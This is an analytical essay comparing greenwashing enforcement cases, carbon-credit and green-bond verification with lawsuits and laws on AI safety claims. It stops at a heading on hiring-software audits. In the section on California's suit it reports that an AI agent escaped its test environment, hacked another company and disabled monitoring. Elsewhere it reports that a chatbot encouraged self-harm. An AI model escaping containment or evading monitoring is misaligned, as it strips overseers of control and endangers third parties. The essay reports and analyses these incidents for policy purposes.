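The index's nine companies are also too few for a reliable correlation, whereas Berg and colleagues had 924. A single company that one rater scored high and another scored low could turn a strong correlation into a weak one. Three leading companies well ahead of several weak ones could produce a high correlation even if the raters disagreed completely about which of the three was safest.

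Specific findings are easier to check than grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led its coverage of the index with the finding that large developers had weakened their safety commitments. Anyone can check that by comparing the old and new versions of a company's safety framework, without first agreeing on how to weigh a broken promise against a good bug bounty programme.

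## What greenwashing enforcement cases punished and whether they deterred

Raters can lower a company's rating, but they rarely see its internal emails. Regulators and courts can demand those emails, compare them with the company's advertising and impose a fine. Several of the best-known greenwashing cases depended on this comparison and were brought under general laws against deception that don't define "green".

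### Claims that a company's own records contradicted

In August 2018 the Australian arm of Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment managers, launched an "Ethically Conscious" bond fund. Its press release gave the impression that every security in the fund had passed an ethical screen covering industries such as fossil fuels and alcohol. In February 2021, about 74% of the fund by value had not been screened.

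In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia examined the company's emails. On 31 July 2018, the firm that did the screening told a senior Vanguard manager that it did not screen treasury bonds or securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans). On 21 August, a certification body warned Vanguard that the screen covered only 15% to 16% of the fund. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48%, when it was probably closer to a quarter.

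Vanguard issued the press release nine days after the warning. In October the same manager asked the index provider, Bloomberg, to correct a misleading fact sheet about the screening. In December Vanguard's claim appeared again in a filmed interview with the manager.

Australian law bans misleading statements about financial services, and the court only had to compare the fund with the criteria Vanguard had advertised, without deciding what "ethical" means. Both sides agreed that Vanguard had not intended to break the law, but the judge found the press release and interview reckless and ordered a A$12.9 million penalty. He was less critical of the fund's formal documents, which claimed screening only for securities issued by companies. That claim was not quite true either, because the screen generally missed private companies.

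ASIC, the regulator that brought the case, had already won an A$11.3 million penalty against the pension provider Mercer (ASIC, 2024). According to CHOICE's *Investing in shares*, Mercer's "Sustainable Plus" options held alcohol, gambling and fossil fuel investments they were supposed to exclude.

DWS, the investment arm of Deutsche Bank, advertised that ESG was in its "DNA". American regulators found that from August 2018 to late 2021 DWS had failed to carry out parts of its own ESG policy properly. It settled charges under the law on investment advisers for $19 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The $25 million in the title of the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes $6 million for a separate matter. According to Banking Dive's *DWS to pay $25M to settle SEC’s ESG, AML probes*, DWS replied that the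 regulators had found no misstatements in its funds' prospectuses and no intent to defraud.

Frankfurt prosecutors investigated the same behaviour as suspected investment fraud and fined DWS €25 million in April 2025. They accepted that the company was changing, but said its public statements "must not go beyond what can actually be implemented", according to AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). DWS admitted its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

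Both cases began with information from inside the company. DWS's former chief sustainability officer, Desiree Fixler, made her allegations public in 2021, and Vanguard reported itself. An outsider could hardly have found out whether DWS's analysts were following an internal policy.

### A net-zero promise without an agreed definition

In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies had misled consumers about its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and to become a major player in the energy transition. The court applied France's general ban on misleading commercial practices. The ruling was the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025).

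TotalEnergies argued that carbon neutrality has no single definition and that no rule requires a private company to stop investing in oil and gas. In *GPF vs TotalEnergies Judgment ENG translation* (2025), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris avoided that dispute by asking what a consumer would understand. It concluded that the words pointed to the Paris climate agreement, which TotalEnergies's board had cited when it presented the strategy. The judges declined to assess whether the company's own route to neutrality would work.

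Scientific studies aligned with that agreement call for rapid cuts in fossil fuel use. TotalEnergies was planning new oil and gas projects and had not told customers that it was following its own scenario. Using the word "ambition" did not protect the company either, because the court thought consumers would hear a commitment.

The judges could not decide this case from the company's records alone. The Paris Agreement and years of climate science had given "carbon neutrality" a meaning they could use, even though no law defined it for companies. A court ruling on a claim that an AI model is "safe" would have no comparable reference.

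The ruling was also narrow. The campaign groups complained about 44 communications, and the court found three misleading, as Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) emphasises. A Jones Day lawyer represented TotalEnergies. Many of the other communications did not contain the disputed phrases, and the court treated most of the rest as corporate news with no direct link to a sale. The three misleading messages were on the website where TotalEnergies sells gas and electricity. AI developers publish many of their safety claims in research reports and blog posts, which a court could also regard as corporate news.

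### Rules aimed at particular claims

General deception law works slowly. TotalEnergies launched its campaign in 2021, the groups sued in 2022 and the court ruled in 2025. EU Directive 2024/825, which began to apply on 27 September 2026, instead restricts generic claims, offset-based neutrality claims and uncertified labels in advance.

The directive also requires a company that advertises a future environmental achievement to have a detailed, realistic plan with measurable, dated targets and the resources to meet them. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to read the findings. An official who doubts a net-zero promise can therefore start by asking for the plan. A company could still fail to follow a thorough plan, but the regular checks should reveal the failure.

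The directive has applied for only ten weeks, which is too short to judge its effect. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) points out that companies may no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is true.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. It would have set standards of evidence for explicit claims such as "carbon neutral" and required an independent verifier to approve each claim before a company could use it.

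The proposed Green Claims Directive collapsed just before the final round of negotiations. On 20 June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. According to Hogan Lovells' *On hold EU pulls the plug on Green Claims Directive*, the Commission objected to an amendment from national governments that would have brought 30 million very small businesses under the law. Italy withdrew its support three days later. Fashion Dive reported that Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's negotiators, said he did not understand the decision because Parliament also wanted to exempt these businesses.

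The proposal then remained formally pending for more than a year. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, proposed withdrawing legislation that had failed to win enough support. The same day, the Austrian chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), welcomed the definitive withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive. The head of its retail and wholesale division said the law would have meant enormous extra work for Austrian traders.

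Businesses in the EU do not need approval before they make a green claim. They must avoid the restricted kinds of claim and be ready to defend the others if someone challenges them. Prior approval would have stopped some false claims before anyone saw them, but honest companies would also have had to pay for checks.

### Fines and the money at stake

Vanguard earned about A$1 million in revenue from its ethical fund between 2018 and 2020, and lost money running it. The penalty was more than twelve times that revenue, so the claim did not pay on the fund alone. But the judge accepted that the claim had also improved Vanguard's reputation as a provider of ethical funds, a benefit nobody could quantify. The penalty was about 4% of the company's 2022 income.

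The legal maximum gave the judge little guidance, because each view of a misleading page counted as a separate breach and Vanguard could in theory have owed billions. ASIC asked for A$21.6 million, and Vanguard suggested at most A$11.25 million.

Penalties elsewhere were smaller in proportion. The €25 million fine in Frankfurt was less than 1% of DWS's annual revenue of roughly €2.8 billion. DWS had already set the money aside and said the fine would not affect its results for the quarter, according to ESG Dive. DWS's American penalty was still far larger than earlier ones for similar failures. Stradley Ronon's *SEC continues to focus on ESG* lists these as $1.5 million for BNY and $4 million for Goldman Sachs.

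The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) ordered TotalEnergies to pay three campaign groups €8,000 each, plus €15,000 in legal costs, which is about seven seconds of revenue for a company with annual sales of around $200 billion. Its other orders were a greater threat. The company had to remove one statement within a month or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, and display a link to the ruling on its sales website for 180 days. An appeal could delay the link, because the court did not make that order enforceable immediately.

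A scandal can have consequences beyond fines. DWS's chief executive resigned in June 2022 after police raids, long before the firm received either penalty. Managers who expect to lose their jobs over a scandal may be more careful than a comparison of fines and revenue would suggest.

### How share prices reacted

Investors could add to the punishment by selling a company's shares. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 greenwashing allegations against 128 large European companies between 2018 and 2023. The researchers collected the allegations by hand from news sites, campaign groups and social media, and dated each by its first credible publication.

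The researchers used the previous 100 trading days and general market trends to estimate how each company's shares would normally have moved. They subtracted this estimate from the actual movement to get the "abnormal" return. For example, if a share was expected to fall 1% but fell 3%, its abnormal return was −2%.

Over the first 11 trading days, the average abnormal return was +0.7% and the median was −0.6%. The average was not significantly different from zero over this or any longer period. The researchers also had four people score how serious each case was. Cases scored as more serious did not lead to significantly larger falls.

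Some companies did suffer. In the first 11 days, returns were about 5 percentage points lower for companies with less than €5 billion in assets than for larger ones, and about 4 points lower when the allegation concerned compliance than when it concerned a company's operations. Each of these groups had only about 20 cases, and the researchers compared many characteristics, so one of the differences could be due to chance. The compliance result makes sense if investors worry more about legal trouble than about dishonesty.

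The average result does not rule out a sizeable loss for greenwashers. Returns varied so much that the true average loss could be about 0.5%, by a rough calculation from the published figures. For a company worth €10 billion, that would be €50 million, twice what DWS paid in Frankfurt. The study also covers allegations, many of which investors may have doubted or already known about.

Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk (2026), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy*, studied how investors reacted to the Green Claims Directive. They found no significant average effect on share prices on any of six dates between March 2023 and June 2024 when news made the law more likely. Among the 1,524 listed EU companies they compared, those with a record of greenwashing had more favourable returns than others, as did those in industries that depend on government contracts.

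This is surprising, because a law against greenwashing should hurt the companies that profit from it. Dutordoir and colleagues suggest the law would have made these companies' future claims more believable, and so more valuable. Investors may also have expected weak enforcement, or had little idea what the law would cost.

News of the planned withdrawal in 2025 had no significant average effect either. Dutordoir and colleagues conclude that the law's benefits outlasted its cancellation. A simpler reading is that most investors never thought the law mattered much. Heavily indebted companies did gain when it failed, though, perhaps because they expected to save on compliance.

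### What companies did afterwards

Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may have little to do with how companies behaved, but the cases give some evidence of conduct. Vanguard set up a team to check its fund documents, trained staff, and wrote rules on when new information must lead to a review. It also checked its other screened funds and found an inaccurate statement about tobacco in one of them, for which it paid A$39,960. A Vanguard director gave this evidence at a hearing on the size of the penalty, when the company had a strong incentive to show improvement, but ASIC did not challenge it.

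Vanguard made most of these changes because it had discovered a problem and expected legal consequences, so the size of the eventual fine cannot explain them. Customers put little pressure on Vanguard, and withdrawals from the fund did not rise noticeably after it corrected its claims in 2021. Vanguard argued that the claims had therefore not mattered to investors, but the judge disagreed because tax and past performance also affect decisions to sell.

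TotalEnergies told the court that it had deleted most of the disputed messages from its websites since the campaign groups sued. Greenpeace accused DWS of scaling back its sustainable finance work in response to the allegations. If so, enforcement made DWS's marketing more accurate but also led it to do less sustainable finance work. However, Greenpeace had campaigned against DWS, and firms across the industry were retreating from ESG in those years for political and commercial reasons.

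### Canada's law and the companies that went quiet

Canada punished green claims under general deception law before it wrote special rules. In 2022 the coffee company Keurig Canada agreed to pay a C$3 million penalty for advertising its single-use pods as recyclable. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the law, had concluded that few local recycling programmes outside British Columbia and Quebec accepted them. The Bureau could check the claim against the programmes' rules without defining "green".

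Amendments to the Competition Act in June 2024 went further by requiring a company that advertises the environmental benefits of its business to be able to prove them with "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. Parliament did not say which methodologies qualify, and the Bureau took a year to publish its final guidance. From June 2025, campaign groups and other private parties could also ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases.

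The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil sands producers, removed everything from its website and social media as the amendments were about to take effect. It blamed uncertainty about the new law. Several of its members also took down environmental statements or added disclaimers. Whether this was successful enforcement or greenhushing on a large scale depends on whether the statements were true.

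Some of what disappeared was probably misleading. The Bureau had been investigating the Alliance's advertising since 2023, after Greenpeace complained. The Alliance's net-zero goal covered emissions from producing oil, but most of the emissions from a barrel of oil come from burning it. A reader who saw only the slogan could easily have missed this.

But the Alliance also deleted ordinary information, such as descriptions of its proposed carbon capture project. Its silence does not prove that it lacked evidence, because a company with careful calculations could still have doubted whether its method counted as internationally recognised, and it would have risked a large penalty to find out. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts silence in a similar situation, except that here the uncertainty came from the law as well as from the company's own records.

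In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed to drop the methodology requirement and to stop private parties from bringing cases under the new rules. It argued that the rules were discouraging investment and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Companies would still need adequate evidence for their claims. Dropping the methodology requirement seems reasonable because the guidance came so late. Ending private cases is harder to defend, since campaign groups brought the case against TotalEnergies and regulators detect few cases.

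The public probably lost little when the oil companies went silent, because large industrial sites in Canada must report their emissions to the government, which publishes the figures. People would have fewer alternatives if an AI developer deleted its test results, so a law on AI safety claims would need to specify acceptable evidence before its penalties took effect.

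## How courts and regulators are testing AI safety claims

No American law defines a safe AI model. Officials who think a developer has misled the public rely mainly on general laws against deception, as regulators did in the best-known greenwashing cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national law, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In 2026 ten states used such laws to sue OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

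### What makes a safety claim deceptive

Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, and companies need evidence for factual claims. The FTC presumes that claims about health or safety are material, but it is unclear whether a court would apply this presumption to a claim about preventing an AI catastrophe.

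Companies often defend a claim as vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. OpenAI's website describes safety as "core to our mission", a phrase that Florida quotes in its lawsuit, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). A judge could easily decide that nobody chooses a chatbot because of such a phrase. A claim that a product has a particular safeguard is much harder to defend as puffery.

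A company can also defend a claim as an honest opinion. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. For example, a developer that says "we believe the risk is very low" implies that it has looked into the risk. The statement would be misleading if the developer had run no tests or had not disclosed that its own testers disagreed.

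The test works differently for each of the five kinds of safety claim:

| Kind of claim | When it is likely to be deceptive | What the company could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Property of a model | The company knew of a serious fault that ordinary users would meet | "Safe" is vague, or an honest opinion |
| Process | Records show no such test, or a test of a different version | Buyers did not care about the test |
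| Activity or spending | Accounts contradict the stated sum | "Safety research" has no official meaning |
| Promise | The company never meant to keep it, or was already breaking it | Circumstances changed |
| Comparison | The company hid tests in which a rival did better | The published tests were a fair choice |

Claims about a process are the easiest to prove false, but they may matter least to ordinary buyers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care who tested it, but a hospital probably would.

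### Settlements over measurable claims

The clearest precedents concern claims that can be checked by counting. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI product summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that an AI model generates). The state's attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

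Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, whenever it advertises such figures, it must either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. The explanation matters because a company can lower its rate of "severe" errors by counting fewer errors as severe.

Demonstrating such a low rate also takes a lot of evidence. A tester who checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support its claim. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours.

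In November 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless objects. In 2022 one school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and half of its alarms were then false. Adjusting the sensitivity could make either of Evolv's claims look true, but not both.

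The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but the FTC imposed no fine. Neither case produced a court ruling, so the terms do not bind other companies, but they show what officials are likely to demand. The US securities regulator has also penalised investment advisers for overstating their use of AI, a different fault known as AI washing.

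### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. It also disputes LinkedIn advertisements that told parents ChatGPT came with parental controls and "always-on teen safety protections". Florida alleges that the free version does not verify users' ages and that parents cannot see records of what their children have told the chatbot.

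According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, OpenAI answered that it has a tool to predict users' ages and gives them the more protective version of ChatGPT when it is not confident of their age. The company also says that parents have tools to monitor their children's use.

Both sides could be right about age checks, because predicting an age is different from verifying it. The court might then have to decide what a parent would understand by "always-on". OpenAI's records could help show how many 14-year-olds the tool mistakes for adults. The advertisement would be much harder to defend if the figure were one in three than if it were one in a hundred.

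Some of Florida's other evidence is less relevant to that advertisement. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites a study in which roughly 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. The figure covers several chatbots, and a wrong answer about an election does not show that parental controls are missing. The study is better evidence against a claim that ChatGPT is reliable.

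Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation for its GPT-4o model to about a week, to launch a day before Google planned to announce a rival. Hurried testing may be careless, but to prove deception Florida would need to identify a public statement that the testing made false. OpenAI's safety framework called for extensive expert evaluation of high-risk systems, so it would matter whether GPT-4o counted as high-risk.

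The October suits make a broader claim. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and given bad medical advice, according to Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans". OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built age-specific protections that many rival products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

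OpenAI's answer is partly persuasive against the claim that ChatGPT is simply unsafe, because hundreds of millions of people use it and a few terrible conversations would not refute a claim that it is reasonably safe for most of them. The states have a stronger argument if they can show that OpenAI knew about a serious risk and left it out of its advertising. Kentucky makes a similar argument against another chatbot company, Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state objects both to claims that the service is safe for minors and to the company's failure to disclose that its chatbots could claim to be real when talking to children.

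Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. The total depends on how a court counts violations. The basic penalty would be $100,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but $1 billion if it counted 100,000 users who saw them.

The state also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Such an order would address a danger, since correcting an advertisement would be enough to end a deception. Florida asked for a similar halt to ChatGPT development on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists that request as undecided.

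Suits like these can be expensive even when they end without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety that covered claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But OpenAI faces a much smaller group than the 42 attorneys general who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

### California's suit and the federal investigation

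On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents, a model that can act on a computer by itself, had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Fifteen states demanded an explanation in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued on 16 November.

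California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while breaking its own policies and testing dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

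California's own account complicates its deception claim. The state says OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but leaves them out or removes them while training and experimenting. A statement that "our models have strong safeguards" could therefore be true of ChatGPT and misleading about the company's research. California has to identify statements that a reasonable person would take to cover both the public models and the research.

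The state must also explain why those statements mattered to consumers. A flawed test environment poses little direct risk to ChatGPT subscribers, though it might pose a great deal to another company's customers. California's second ground, public nuisance, avoids this problem because it concerns dangerous conduct and doesn't require a false statement. A win on that ground alone would offer little guidance on safety claims.

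The suit also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. The complaint cites the company's report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers might conclude that they should publish less, which would be the AI version of greenhushing. California could reply that OpenAI disclosed selectively. The state describes the company's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

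The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The article attributes these details to one unnamed person, who also said that the FTC planned to make executives testify.

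Asking for marketing material and incident records together would let investigators compare what each company said with what it knew, as the Australian court did with Vanguard's emails. The demands are a way to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and do not mean that the FTC has found either company's claims deceptive.

### Laws written for safety statements

Legislators have also begun to regulate developers' safety statements directly. The main laws cover only the most powerful models and focus more on large-scale dangers than on everyday harm.

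| Law | Main duty | Rule on statements | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Penalties for false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
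| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Penalties for giving the European Commission misleading information | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers would normally fall outside this definition, even if one child were badly hurt as a result.

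The law also exempts statements about catastrophic risk that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that rates a risk "very low" and raises the rating three months later has not broken the law if the first rating was honest and reasonable given the evidence at the time. Without this exemption, companies might stop publishing sincere forecasts. A company that had run no tests could not rely on sincerity alone, because its statement must also be reasonable.

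In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation under SB 53 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have taken public action on the complaint.

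That dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to rules they write themselves. A vague framework is easier to comply with and harder for critics to check than a precise one. A court could remove some of the advantage of vagueness by reading unclear wording as an ordinary reader would, as the Paris court did with TotalEnergies's carbon neutrality claims.

News reports of the California attorney general's November suit mention the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as its grounds, but not SB 53. The attorney general may have had good reasons to use older law. The Unfair Competition Law covers harm of any size and has no equivalent good-faith exemption. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count far more violations.

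The EU relies more on what developers tell officials. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Signatories with the most powerful models send the European Commission a safety framework and a report on each model. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Developers may report more frankly to officials than they would in public, but customers see less of what they report.

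### When a company changes its promise

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes breaking a promise riskier for the company than withdrawing it.

Anthropic changed its safety commitments on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing work on more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. It also adds regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic treats as targets rather than firm commitments.

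Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. Critics can reasonably answer that competition was foreseeable when it made the original promise, and that a commitment means little if it lapses when it becomes hard to keep. Both arguments are about whether the change was wise, while whether anyone was deceived depends on what Anthropic intended and said at the time.

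Suppose a developer promises in March to pause if its safeguards fall behind. In December its directors secretly decide to drop the promise, and in February they publish the change. A sales brochure that repeats the promise in January is misleading, even though the promise was sincere in March and the February announcement was honest. The company would also be at legal risk if it had already passed the point at which it promised to pause, or if it described the weaker policy as stricter.

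By this standard, Anthropic's revision looks like a lawful change of policy. The company published the new text and gave its reasons, and earlier versions had allowed for amendments. That conclusion could change if internal records showed that executives had abandoned the pause while still advertising it.

Some promises are harder to withdraw because people have already acted on them. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. Customers could not take that data back. An AI safety framework, by contrast, mostly concerns future models, and a customer who dislikes a revised framework can usually leave. People who took a job at the company or invested in it because of the old promise may have a stronger complaint.

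A government can also make a promise binding, so that a company cannot withdraw it by publishing a new policy. When California cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed an agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

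### Safety statements to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public faces a second set of rules. Investors can sue over a materially misleading statement if the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. They don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness if the statement is in the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but not forecasts made in a company's first public share sale.

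Boeing's case shows that a general safety claim can lead to regulatory action. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The claim might have passed as opinion or vague praise if an internal review had not already found that the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem, which the press release did not mention. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle with the securities regulator, without admitting or denying the findings.

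Risk warnings can also mislead investors if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a fault that had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept describing such problems to investors as things that might happen. In 2021 an appeals court allowed investors to sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A developer whose agents have already escaped from a test environment would run a similar risk if it told investors only that they "could" escape.

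These rules give companies a reason to disclose bad news, which advertising law often does not. However, lawyers tend to respond by listing every danger they can think of. A thirty-page filing that lists hacking, lawsuits, power cuts and human extinction may protect the company but leave investors unable to tell which of these risks the company considers likely.

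## The record of third-party verification

Investors who cannot tell which of a developer's warnings to take seriously could turn to third-party verification. How much this helps depends on what the verifier checks. A verifier may confirm only that a document exists, or it may also check whether the document's figures are right or whether the claimed effect is real.

A developer could call a safety claim "independently verified" after very different kinds of checks. Suppose it announces that a new safeguard has halved the number of dangerous answers its model gives. One verifier might confirm that the company has published a test report. Another might repeat the test and get the same numbers. A third might check whether the safeguard caused the drop, which might have happened anyway because the company banned its most troublesome users that month.

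### Carbon credits

A carbon credit certifies that a project has kept a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere or removed it. A forest protection project earns credits for trees that people did not cut down, so its developer must estimate how many they would have cut down without the project. Nobody can check this estimate, called the counterfactual baseline, by direct observation.

Suppose the developer of a forest project predicts that the area would lose 2,000 hectares of trees a year without protection, and satellite pictures show a loss of 500. If each hectare holds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 600,000 credits (1,500 × 400). If comparable unprotected forests lost only 700 hectares, however, the project saved 200 hectares and should have earned 80,000 credits. An auditor could check the pictures, the carbon per hectare and the multiplication, find no mistakes,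 and approve 7.5 times as many credits as the project should have earned.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested whether 26 projects in six countries had reduced deforestation. They compared each project with a combination of unprotected areas that had a similar history of deforestation. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen published enough information to compare their credits with the estimated reductions. These 18 were expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, of which only 5.4 million (6%) would have represented real reductions.

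Verra, the American nonprofit that certifies most credits of this kind, replied that such comparison areas miss local threats to a particular forest. Some scientists also criticised the forest maps that West and colleagues used. Verra was already revising its rules, and in November 2023 it published a method that bases baselines on deforestation across a whole region instead of letting project developers choose them.

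The projects may still have reduced deforestation. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño et al., 2022) found 47% less deforestation in 40 forest projects than on similar unprotected land during the first five years. But a project can protect trees and still sell far too many credits. In the example above, deforestation was 29% lower than in comparable forests, but most of the credits were worthless.

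Carbon credits have overstated emission reductions outside forestry too. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits ever issued, and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for cleaner cooking stoves. Wind power projects had no statistically significant effect, probably because investors would have built many of the wind farms anyway.

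Auditors had checked these projects, but mainly against the certifier's own rules. If the rules allow a generous baseline, even an honest and careful auditor will approve it. The back-checks that exposed false readings in Gujarat would not have helped, because a second auditor following the same rules would have approved the same credits. Auditors and certifiers also had a financial incentive to approve credits, since the project developer usually chose and paid the auditor, and the certifier collected a fee for each credit.

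### Green bonds

Outside review has a better record with green bonds, whose issuers promise to spend the borrowed money on environmental projects. Many issuers pay an outside reviewer to judge whether the planned projects qualify as green. Flammer (2020), in *Green Bonds*, compared companies that issued them with similar companies that issued ordinary bonds. The green issuers' environmental performance improved afterwards, mainly when a third party had certified the bond. Fatica and Panzica (2021), in *Green bonds as a tool against climate change?*, found that issuers' emissions fell relative to their assets, and by more when the bonds had an external review.

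Neither study can establish that the reviews caused the improvement, because companies chose whether to pay for one. A company that has already decided to close its coal plant has good reason to issue a green bond and little to fear from a reviewer. Its emissions would have fallen even without the review. Researchers can match companies by size, industry and past emissions, but not by their directors' private plans.

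Despite this selection, the reviews can still be useful to investors. If companies with serious plans are the ones that volunteer for review, investors can use the reviews to find them. The reviews would lose this value if they were mandatory, unless reviewers were prepared to fail some companies. The same applies to AI developers that invite outside evaluators. People may learn something about a developer from the invitation, but it doesn't show that the evaluators made its models safer.

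### New York City's audits of hiring software

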